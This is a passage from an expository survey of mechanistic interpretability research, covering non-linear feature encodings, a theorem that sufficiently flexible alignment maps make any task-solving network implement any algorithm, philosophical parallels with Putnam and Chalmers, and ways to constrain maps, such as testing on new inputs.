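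The researchers first used a variant of DAS to look for a separate linear subspace for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. They found neither in the smallest networks, even though these networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly. However, the gates controlling how much each new token changes the vector closed gradually over the sequence, which suggested that the network gives each token a direction and each position a scale.

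Suppose the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then produces a vector with 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. Both occurrences of A lie along the same direction and differ only in scale. To change the third token to B, we subtract 0.01 along A and add 0.01 along B. No direction contains only the third token, because every position uses the same directions. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, and they learned the scales from the network to test it. The table gives the share of interventions that worked.

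| Intervention | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

DAS found linear variables in equally small control networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input, so the zeros are unlikely to be a failure of the search. The networks seem to use separate subspaces only when they have room for them. In the largest networks, both the linear and the onion interventions succeed, so even a network with a perfect linear description can have a good non-linear one.

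### Circles and curves

The best-known challenges to the linear picture in large language models are weaker than the onion. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether some features need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude would not count, because they can vary independently. The loop of weekdays that Bhalla and colleagues described seems irreducible. Engels and colleagues found it as a circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and interventions showed that the models use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

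On such a circle, Monday might be at (1, 0) and Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97). If we replace only Monday's first coordinate with Wednesday's, we get (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre and matches no day. Replacing both coordinates gives Wednesday. Under rotations, the day therefore counts as a feature only if we allow it two dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite these circles as evidence for non-linear encoding, but Engels and colleagues call them linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

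Within such a subspace, the shape that the activations form still matters for some interventions. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted one curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each day of the week and another through its output probabilities. They did the same for months, letters and ages. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the activations gave lower correlations of 0.89 for days, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

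The researchers then moved the activations gradually from one value to another. The answer passed through the days in order when they followed the curve, much as Bhalla and colleagues had found. When they followed a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model's estimate of a normal distribution. Moving the activations in a straight line towards a higher mean also made the predicted distribution much wider.

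These results count against the common practice of changing a feature by adding a fixed vector, but they are weaker evidence against linear alignment maps. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves after reducing the activations to 64 dimensions with a linear method, so a linear subspace contains the whole curve. An interchange intervention on that subspace copies a position that the source produced, so it doesn't require knowing the curve's shape.

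### The search for a non-linear variable in a language model

In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model realises non-linearly. They already knew of the circular representations, and neither these nor the newer curved ones are counterexamples, since both fit inside linear subspaces. A counterexample would be a variable that a non-linear map can isolate but no rotation can, even using several dimensions.

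A competition based on *MIB* offers one possible sign of such variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team added non-linear steps to DAS. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average IIA rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. But a single squashing function did about as well as a much more flexible neural network, and that network operated only during training, so the improvement may come from a better search rather than from a non-linear encoding. For the carried digit, which *MIB* had suggested might be non-linear, the team's method scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

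*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a stronger candidate, a feature in two pretrained chat models that a non-linear map captures but a linear map trained in the same way does not. Kim did not run the same search on models with random weights, so the non-linear map may have constructed the feature instead of finding it.

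## The proof that unrestricted maps make every network implement every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can always construct the variables an experimenter is looking for. If every reversible map counts as an alignment map and five assumptions hold, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves the same task.

The map in the proof recodes each hidden layer separately and leaves the input and output layers unchanged. The interventions are interchange interventions, including repeated ones, where the copied value comes from a run that the experimenter has already changed. The network must agree with the algorithm after every intervention.

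### The five assumptions

First, the set of possible inputs must be countable, meaning that one could number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Text meets this condition because every prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Digital images also meet it because their pixels take finitely many values. A network that accepts arbitrary real numbers does not meet it.

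Second, no layer may lose information about the input, so two different inputs must never produce the same activations. Some networks break this rule, for example when a ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0. But Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights gives different inputs different activations with probability 1, if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight had one particular value, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling that value. They have no such proof for trained networks, but when they ran 1.28 million random inputs through a network trained on hierarchical equality, no two produced the same activations.

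Third, for each possible output, every layer must have some setting of its activations that produces it. Language models could violate this because the last activation vector has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so some tokens might never get the highest score, whatever the vector is. Earlier work found that this rarely happens in practice.

Fourth, the algorithm has to fit into the network. Each variable needs a neuron in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer needs at least one spare neuron. Large networks have plenty of room for the small algorithms that researchers usually test.

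Finally, the network has to give the right answer on every input, since otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm even without an intervention. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable because researchers seldom look for an algorithm in a network that cannot do the task. Taken literally, though, the requirement excludes any network that makes even one mistake.

### A network with four inputs

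To see how the proof works, suppose a network receives two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and has to output p. Its hidden layer has two neurons; the first holds p and the second holds q. The network outputs 1 if the first neuron is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the second neuron has no effect on the output.

A roundabout algorithm for the same task sets X to 1 if p = q and to 0 otherwise, then answers 1 if X = q and 0 otherwise. If p is 1 and q is 0, for example, X is 0, which equals q, so the answer is 1. The network does not appear to run this algorithm, since its output does not depend on q. If we treat either neuron as X and replace its value on the base input with its value on the source input, the network matches the algorithm for only 8 of the 16 pairs of base and source.

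We can build a better map by numbering the four inputs. Each input produces different activations, so a reversible map can replace those activations with two new coordinates that each hold the input's number.

| Input | p, q (and the activations) | New coordinates | X | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 1 | 1 |

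We assign the first coordinate to X and leave the second spare. The first coordinate holds more information than X, but causal abstraction lets us merge its values, so 1 and 4 count as X = 1, and 2 and 3 count as X = 0.

With input 1 as the base and input 2 as the source, copying the first coordinate from the source gives (2, 1), which no input produces. The map has to turn (2, 1) back into activations before the network can continue, and we can choose which ones. After this swap, the algorithm outputs 1, because X becomes 0 and the base's q is 0. We therefore map (2, 1) to the activations (2, 0), which make the network output 1.

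There are twelve mixed pairs like this, and the algorithm outputs 1 for six of them and 0 for the other six. We can send the first six to the activations (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on up to (7, 0), and the others to (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and so on down to (−6, 0). Any reversible rule will do for the rest of the plane. The network's output now matches the algorithm's on all 16 swaps, an IIA of 100%.

In the swap between inputs 1 and 2, the first neuron is 0 and the network outputs 0 in both runs, so the 1 after the swap comes from the map. The map's two coordinates record which inputs were the source and the base, and the activations it assigns amount to a table of the algorithm's answers.

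### The general proof

Sutter and colleagues apply this construction one layer at a time. In a layer that holds some of the algorithm's variables, they make each new coordinate encode every state the network can reach as a different real number. This is possible because the reachable states are countable and the real numbers are not. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, and therefore the values of those variables.

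After a swap, the mixed state determines what the algorithm would answer. By the third assumption, some activations produce that answer. Since the network's function is continuous, all activations in a small region around them produce it too. The region contains uncountably many points and there are only countably many mixed states, so there is always an unused activation for the map to use. The spare coordinate encodes the earlier variables, including any changes from earlier interventions, for later layers.

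This argument requires activations to be exact real numbers. A computer stores them with limited precision, so each layer of an actual network has finitely many states, which may be too few for the argument to work.

The construction also requires choosing separately where the map sends each mixed state, which isn't possible with a linear map. In a layer with two neurons, for example, a linear map's values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine its values everywhere else.

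### Training the maps

The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. Each network is a stack of steps like the one that turns (a, b) into (a, b + a²), but with learned functions in place of a². More layers and more neurons per layer make the map more flexible.

Ten-layer maps fitted the "both relations" algorithm almost perfectly to the trained hierarchical equality network. The most flexible maps scored more than 80% in the network's first layer even before training, and simpler maps began to score well as the network learned the task.

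A second task gives a clearer test because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. Given three pairs of items, the answer is True if the second pair is equal and at least one of the other pairs is too. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs are both equal and whether the last two are both equal, then returns True if either holds. The other checks whether the second pair is equal and whether the first or third is, then returns True if both hold. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks so that swapping chosen groups of neurons in the second layer had the effects that the first algorithm predicts. They trained others in the same way to follow the second algorithm.

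With linear maps, the algorithm used in training scored almost perfectly in the second layer, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in the first set of networks and about 65% in the second. With reversible networks, which are more flexible maps, these differences almost disappeared, so one could no longer tell from the scores which algorithm the network had been trained to implement.

### Language models that cannot do the task

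Sutter and colleagues also studied four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a text such as "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm then answers with the other name. Replacing the variable's value with the one from a source sentence in which the first person is the giver should change the answer above to "Ben". The maps acted on the middle layer, assigned half of its dimensions to the variable, and were trained on a million interventions.

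Only the two larger models learned the task, but the maps aligned all four models to the algorithm perfectly when the models' weights were random. The maps could also align the trained versions of the two smaller models, though less accurately. The accuracy may be lower because the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information in them harder to extract.

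The theorem does not apply to models that fail the task, because they violate its fifth assumption, but a map can still succeed on them. If the network with four inputs gave the wrong output for all four, the map could still send each of the twelve mixed pairs to activations that produce the required answer. Errors would remain only when the base and the source were the same input.

How flexible a map had to be to score well depended on how far training had progressed. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. Eight-layer maps scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Four-layer maps did nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000, perhaps because the model was then predicting mostly from token frequency and ignoring the context. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect scores later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect scores only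 once training was complete, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

Linear maps find the variable at about the time the model learns the task, so the linear result intuitively seems like the real one. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but write that they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

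### Maps that exist but do not carry over

The theorem also covers "first item", the algorithm that stores only w, but the reversible maps stayed near 50% on it, as did linear maps and single neurons. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. A map trained on 1.28 million interventions scored no more than 55% on its own training set, while a map trained on only 1,000 scored over 99% on its own.

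The trained network still holds the information about w because it maps different inputs to different states, but some of those states are very close together. Sutter and colleagues searched a large sample for the closest pairs of inputs. Among pairs that agreed on both relations, the closest were 0.085 apart as inputs and 0.00033 apart in the third layer. Among pairs that differed in at least one relation, these distances were 0.16 and 0.015. A map that recovers w from the third layer therefore has to magnify tiny differences between states.

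Reversible networks with many layers failed to learn the map for the "first item" algorithm but learned the maps for the other algorithms well. Geiger, Harding and Icard nonetheless describe the maps in general as strikingly hard to find and write that even these networks could not learn them.

In most of these experiments, the maps also worked on interventions they had not been trained on. The theorem does not guarantee this, because a table of answers has no entry for a new input. Sutter and colleagues have no explanation for it. For the language models, part of the reason may be that the new test sentences reused names from the training sentences.

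When the researchers trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, they found none that worked for the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. The success on random weights therefore seems to have depended on testing with names used in training, at least in this model.

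### The non-linear representation dilemma

An experimenter who allows only linear maps will miss variables that are encoded non-linearly, such as the positions that small recurrent networks store as magnitudes. Allowing every reversible map avoids this, but the search could then succeed for any algorithm, so success is no evidence for one algorithm over another. Experimenters can use maps of intermediate complexity, but they have no agreed principle for deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

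Researchers faced the same problem with probes. A simple probe may miss information that a layer contains, while a powerful one may learn to compute the property itself. Interventions that rely on a learned map share this weakness, though interventions had seemed to avoid it, because the map can do some of the computing. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to believe the variables are encoded linearly.

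### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If he is right, saying that the brain implements a particular computation means little. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, therefore describes the argument as a threat to computational views of the mind.

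Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's reasoning for an object such as a rock. Over the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, signals from its surroundings keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Each minute therefore has its own set of states. If an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, we can label the rock's states in the odd minutes A and those in the even minutes B. The rock then goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.

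John Searle similarly argued that his wall could count as running WordStar, a word processor. Shagrir mentions an earlier version from the 1970s, attributed to Ian Hinckfuss, in which a bucket of water in the sun implements the functional organisation of a person.

Chalmers replied that going through the right sequence of states once is not enough. A state labelled A must lead to one labelled B under other conditions too, and the automaton's other rules must also hold, including those for states that never came up. Nothing ensures this for the rock, which might have behaved differently if the sun had come out at 12:03. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered with the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the sequence of states in a single run. Chalmers had already distinguished a trace from an implementation.

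### Automata with structured states

Chalmers also found that the stricter requirement is too easy to satisfy for simple automata. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With suitable labels, this object implements every automaton that takes no inputs. If it also keeps a record of all its inputs, it implements every automaton that gives the same outputs as it does. For example, suppose one machine works out whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way, while another always outputs zero without calculating anything. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the second machine would count as implementing the first.

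Chalmers concluded that these automata have too little structure, and proposed automata whose states consist of several components. Each component has its own rule, which may depend on the other components, and each must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of component states. This is close to constructive abstraction, with physical regions in place of cells.

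Even this definition admits a false implementation. Suppose every component of a system records the previous state of all the components, as well as the latest input. However we recombine the components, each new record shows exactly which combination it came from, so we can label the records to follow any rules we like. Chalmers thought such a system should not count, but he had no precise condition that excluded it. He pointed out that it could not exist in practice. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long.

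The proof by Sutter and colleagues uses much the same device. Each new coordinate identifies the whole state of the layer, so the runs that contributed to a mixed state can be identified from its parts. In the mathematics, a single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information, so the network does not have to grow. Any network that gives different inputs different internal states already contains the information the map requires, so it does not need an unusual design.

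The theorem therefore applies even to accounts of implementation that were meant to be safe from Putnam's argument. The network and the algorithm agree on every input, not just along one run. They also agree after every interchange intervention, which depends on how the later layers respond to the changed activations. Each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinate, which an experimenter can set without changing the others. The construction violates only one of Chalmers's conditions, that each component have its own physical region, because a new coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer. He had warned that the structure disappears if "an arbitrary global mapping" determines the components.

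The theorem covers only networks that already solve the task, whereas Putnam's claim applied to rocks as well as computers. Chalmers accepted that one system can implement several automata at once, and thought that computational descriptions would be empty only if every system implemented all of them. Shagrir argues that even the stricter theories allow a physical system to implement several complex automata at once. For networks that meet the five assumptions, the theorem goes further and allows every algorithm for the task that fits.

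Requiring each variable to have its own region would block the proof. But in a neural network, each variable would then need its own neurons, which would also rule out the rotation that fits "both relations" to trained networks. Chalmers suspected that the condition was too strict. A computer with virtual memory can move a variable around, so the variable has no fixed region, but we still want to say that the computer implements the program.

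Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion and keep their definition of implementation. They regard causal explanation as a matter of manipulation and control, and the maps in the proof do provide control. Someone with the map for the four-input network could set X and get the output that the roundabout algorithm would give. On their view, the network does implement that algorithm, but this need not explain the network's behaviour or help anyone predict its output on new inputs.

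## Grounds for accepting some maps and rejecting others

The belief that a network has one true set of features rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A trained network computes its answers through definite variables, which exist whether or not anybody looks for them.
2. The network's causal structure fixes which variables these are.
3. Interventions reveal that structure.

If all three are true, a researcher who runs enough interventions can find the features and has nothing left to choose.

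Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of the first premise in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Smith's suggestion that a network could follow a rule without representing it counts against this, but participants in the debate about alignment maps mostly assume the premise without argument.

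The theorem by Sutter and colleagues undermines the premise that causal structure determines the variables. A reversible recoding preserves every causal fact about the network, so those facts alone give no reason to prefer one recoding over another.

Interventions also have problems that do not depend on the choice of map. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes two. If two neurons are both on and either is enough to turn on the output, switching off one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. It is also possible that A affects B and B can affect C, but A never affects C. This happens if A switches B between 1 and 2, and C depends only on whether B is zero.

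*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual measure of a component's effect in activation patching also includes its interactions with other components. For example, if the output is the product of two components, raising the first from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the output when the second is 1, but 6 when the second is 3.

### Accepting every map and asking more of explanations

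Geiger, Harding and Icard give up the premise that causal structure picks out one set of variables. On their account, a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped to it. They compare the theorem by Sutter and colleagues to older results, such as one by Conant and Ashby from 1970, in which an agent's success at a task implies that it has a certain internal structure. People often present those results as good news. The theorem's proof can be read the same way, as a method for controlling a network in the terms of any suitable algorithm.

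If we only wanted to explain an exactly specified behaviour of one network at one moment, Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what more we could demand. But researchers observe only a small sample of a network's behaviour, often want to know what the network will do after further training, and have only a rough idea of the task's boundaries. They therefore need explanations that also work for untested inputs.

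Suppose a child passes the hierarchical equality test with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she uses the "both relations" algorithm, she should also pass when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, whatever in her brain stands for "same" covers faces but not sameness in general. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect an algorithm to predict such cases only if the map picks out parts that are native to how the system works. They think this also explains why people hesitate to say that the circuit M\*, which stores its answer, runs "both relations".

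On this view, once a network meets the theorem's assumptions, learning that it implements an algorithm adds nothing to knowing that it solves the task. Useful evidence has to come from the extra demands on an explanation, which depend on its purpose. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. Two researchers with different aims could then settle on different features in the same network without either being wrong.

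### Maps that later layers could read

One way to keep the premise is to count only variables that the rest of the network can easily read. Neuroscientists often reason this way when they use linear regression to look for a model's features in brain recordings. If a weighted sum of the activity recovers a variable, a downstream neuron could too. The tables of answers in the proof would be very hard for any later layer to read.

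The difficulty is deciding how much reading to allow. In M\*, the variable E₂, which says whether y = z, is

E₂ = 1 − ReLU(D₁ − D₂) − ReLU(D₂ − D₁).

No weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ gives E₂, but two ReLU neurons followed by a sum do. So E₂ is a feature of M\* if we allow one layer of ordinary neurons, but not if we allow only a linear readout. Yet nothing in M\* reads E₂, because the output copies D₂. So the fact that later layers could read a variable is poor evidence that they do.

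Sutter and colleagues note that networks compute non-linear functions, so they need not, in principle, encode information linearly. The small recurrent networks that store positions as magnitudes use a code that no linear map can separate. We could instead allow any map that the remaining layers can compute, but then early layers would have more features than late ones simply because more layers follow them. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite some neuroscientists who think that arbitrary linear maps already permit too much and others who think that linear maps may be needlessly restrictive.

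### Charging for complexity

An experimenter could also accept every map but lower its score based on how much of the computation the map itself might be doing. This corrects the assumption that interventions reveal the network's structure, since a swap made through a learned map may reveal the map's structure instead.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probes, in which every word gets a random label. Nothing in a network's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's score on the control task from its score on the real one. By this measure, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels is weaker evidence that the network encodes parts of speech than one that scores 94% and 70%.

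In 2020, Voita and Titov instead counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity. None of these proposals established how much accuracy should justify a given amount of complexity. The paper containing the theorem about alignment maps, which Pimentel co-wrote, finds no principled way to make this trade-off for maps either.

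Counting bits would at least penalise the map for the small network that outputs p and ignores q. To fit the roundabout algorithm, that map must list activations for twelve mixed states, whereas "output p" needs no list. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions, so a short description may be more likely to be the right one. But that evidence is about which solution a network learns, not how its activations encode it. Length also depends on the language of the description. The map from (a, b) to (a, b + a²) is short if squaring is a basic operation, but much longer if we must build squaring from weighted sums and ReLUs.

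Researchers can check a map without a measure of complexity by running the same search on a network with random weights, which has not learned any algorithm, and comparing the scores. Joshi and colleagues warn that even well-designed metrics can confirm structure that hardly differs from random baselines if researchers have not said precisely what they are looking for. The eight-layer maps that Sutter and colleagues trained fail this check, because they fitted the algorithm for indirect object identification perfectly to random language models.

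A test that fails the check is uninformative, so the trained network may still have the variable. Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's would be misleading. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before, so the difference would be negative, even though they probably had no algorithm to lose before training.

### Natural properties and representational content

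Geiger, Harding and Icard also consider restrictions from outside the theory of causation, such as allowing only natural properties. Having a certain mass is a natural property because things that share it are alike in a way that matters to physics, whereas being either an electron or a chair is a property that groups unlike things. The maps in the proof seem unnatural in the same way, because they group activations that have nothing in common except the answer the algorithm requires.

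Nobody has a test for naturalness in activation space. If the architecture determines which units are natural, they are the neurons to which a non-linearity is applied. But the "both relations" algorithm fits trained networks much better when its variables are mapped to rotated axes. Calling those axes natural because the algorithm fits them would be circular.

Another restriction requires a part of the network to *represent* what the algorithm's variable stands for. Harding's three criteria for this are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The variable E₂ in "both relations" meets all three. If y and z are faces, E₂ carries information about whether their expressions match, and the algorithm uses this information to compute its answer. If both faces are smiling and we set E₂ to 0, it misrepresents them as different, which makes the answer wrong.

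The criteria are less helpful for deciding between maps. For the network that ignores q, the roundabout algorithm has a variable X that indicates whether p = q. The map's first coordinate carries this information because it records the whole input. The network doesn't seem to use the information, since q never affects its output. But if we test for use by changing X through the map, the output changes as the algorithm predicts, so X passes. If an experimenter's intervention can count as misrepresentation, X meets that criterion too.

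The criteria would exclude X only if we could find out what a network uses without relying on the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a stricter proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which talk of representation is justified only when the representation plays a pivotal role in how a system generalises. His proposal turns a question about content into one that experiments can address.

### Testing the map on new inputs

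We can rule out maps that merely store a table of answers by counting an alignment as evidence about the network only if it also holds for inputs that weren't used to fit it. Like a penalty for complexity, this test repairs the premise about interventions, but it doesn't require us to decide how much accuracy justifies added complexity. In one case, it distinguished a trained language model from a random one when scores on familiar inputs did not. The maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to the random model failed when the names in the sentences changed, while those for the trained model still worked.

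*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether variables located on one version of a task could predict a model's behaviour on other versions. The researchers used Llama 3 8B Instruct and five tasks: indirect object identification, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know about Harry Potter. They changed details that should not matter, such as the currency sign, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be correct.

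Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this for indirect object identification:

1. Use distributed alignment search (DAS) on inputs that the model answers correctly, to find the subspace that records whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on a new input, for example one with Chinese names, and record its activations in that subspace.
3. Copy them into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answered correctly.
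4. Check whether each of these runs now gives the name that the algorithm would give. If the answer to the new input is the first name, a run on "Anna and Ben" should now produce "Anna".
5. The more often this works, the more likely the model is to have answered the new input correctly.

The idea is that if a model has computed the variable properly, its value should also work in other contexts. Huang and colleagues compared the method with the model's confidence in its own answer, and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the prompt's last token. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table covers five of the ten altered tasks and, for confidence, shows the best of four variants.

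| Change to the task | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| City question in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Misleading extra option in the exam | 65% → 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Harry Potter question reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

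Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered tasks, but it had no such lead on the original tasks. The probe predicted the model's answers about prices better, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. But with the new currency sign, the probe's score fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation's fell by only 0.05.

A variation on the city task shows the same pattern. The prompt began with two example cities from a single country. The model was right 89% of the time with Vietnamese examples and 72% of the time with Surinamese ones. With the Surinamese examples, the best confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

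The results also suggest a way to choose between maps. Subspaces with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but this no longer held when IIA was close to 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that if two subspaces have a similar IIA, we might prefer the one that predicts correctness better.

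The study tested only linear maps, however, so it does not show that complicated maps predict worse. In the experiment with new names, the trained model's non-linear map did even better than its linear one. Testing on new inputs therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, but gave no reason to prefer the linear map.

Prediction also does not require causal variables. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to judge whether parentheses were balanced, using examples that left the rule ambiguous. They found that tools that only observe a network could predict its behavior on inputs unlike its training examples.

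There may be even simpler ways to predict behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts in which another language model had done something unexpected, and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Giving Claude tools that read the other model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The tools did not intervene on variables located in advance, so this result does not contradict that of Huang and colleagues. But Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with a capable reader of the transcript. For indirect object identification and prices, the algorithm itself gives the right answer,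 so a reader can spot the model's mistakes without using its activations.

When an alignment fails on a new input, either the map was wrong or the network has switched to another method. Checking whether the network's answer is correct can help distinguish the two. If the alignment fails mostly on inputs that the network also gets wrong, the map is probably tracking something the network relies on. If it fails while the answers stay right, the map or the algorithm was too narrow. Counterfactual simulation scores well only when alignment failures commonly coincide with wrong answers.

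### What a finite set of inputs leaves open

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives an example of an abstraction that fits the tested inputs but misdescribes the network. The network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. A hidden neuron passes the value of X₁ to the output, and X₂ has no effect. The only inputs tested are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

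An algorithm that passes a single input through an intermediate variable to the output fits the network equally well whether its input corresponds to X₁ or X₂, provided that its intermediate variable corresponds to the hidden neuron. For example, setting the hidden neuron and the intermediate variable to 1 on the input (0, 0) changes the output of both the network and the algorithm to 1. The mistake of mapping the algorithm's input to X₂ shows up only on an input such as (1, 0), where the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. Setting X₂ on its own would expose the mistake, but only by creating such an input, which the example excludes.

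The discussion under the post extends this to any number of inputs. Suppose an algorithm is a valid abstraction of some network on inputs 1 to n. We can build a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but gives a different output from the algorithm on input n + 1. The abstraction is then valid for the second network on the first n inputs but fails on the next one. No finite set of successful tests can rule out such a failure without further assumptions about the network.

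The post's author considers this unsurprising and is more concerned that the abstraction gets the mechanism wrong even for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A commenter suggested attaching the condition X₁ = X₂ to the explanation. The author replied that the condition would make the explanation's predictions correct but would not make it a good account of what the network does.

The remedy is to vary the two inputs separately, which natural data may not allow. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that recovers concepts from pairs of texts that differ in a few respects. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method will not recover them as separate concepts. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

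### Disclosing the assumptions

If evidence supports a map only under certain assumptions, researchers can at least state those assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that this should be standard, as it is in econometrics. Researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In a numbered section, they would list each assumption, how to test it or what would count against it, and how the conclusions would change if it failed. The argument for true features would still rest on all three of its premises, but researchers would now state them openly as assumptions.

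To show the need, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including the one that introduced DAS. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four stated none. No paper tested whether its assumptions were false, but three looked at how sensitive the results were. Five papers used a performance measure, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces a behaviour, to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it. Three more did so with caveats, and the other two were critiques of such measures.

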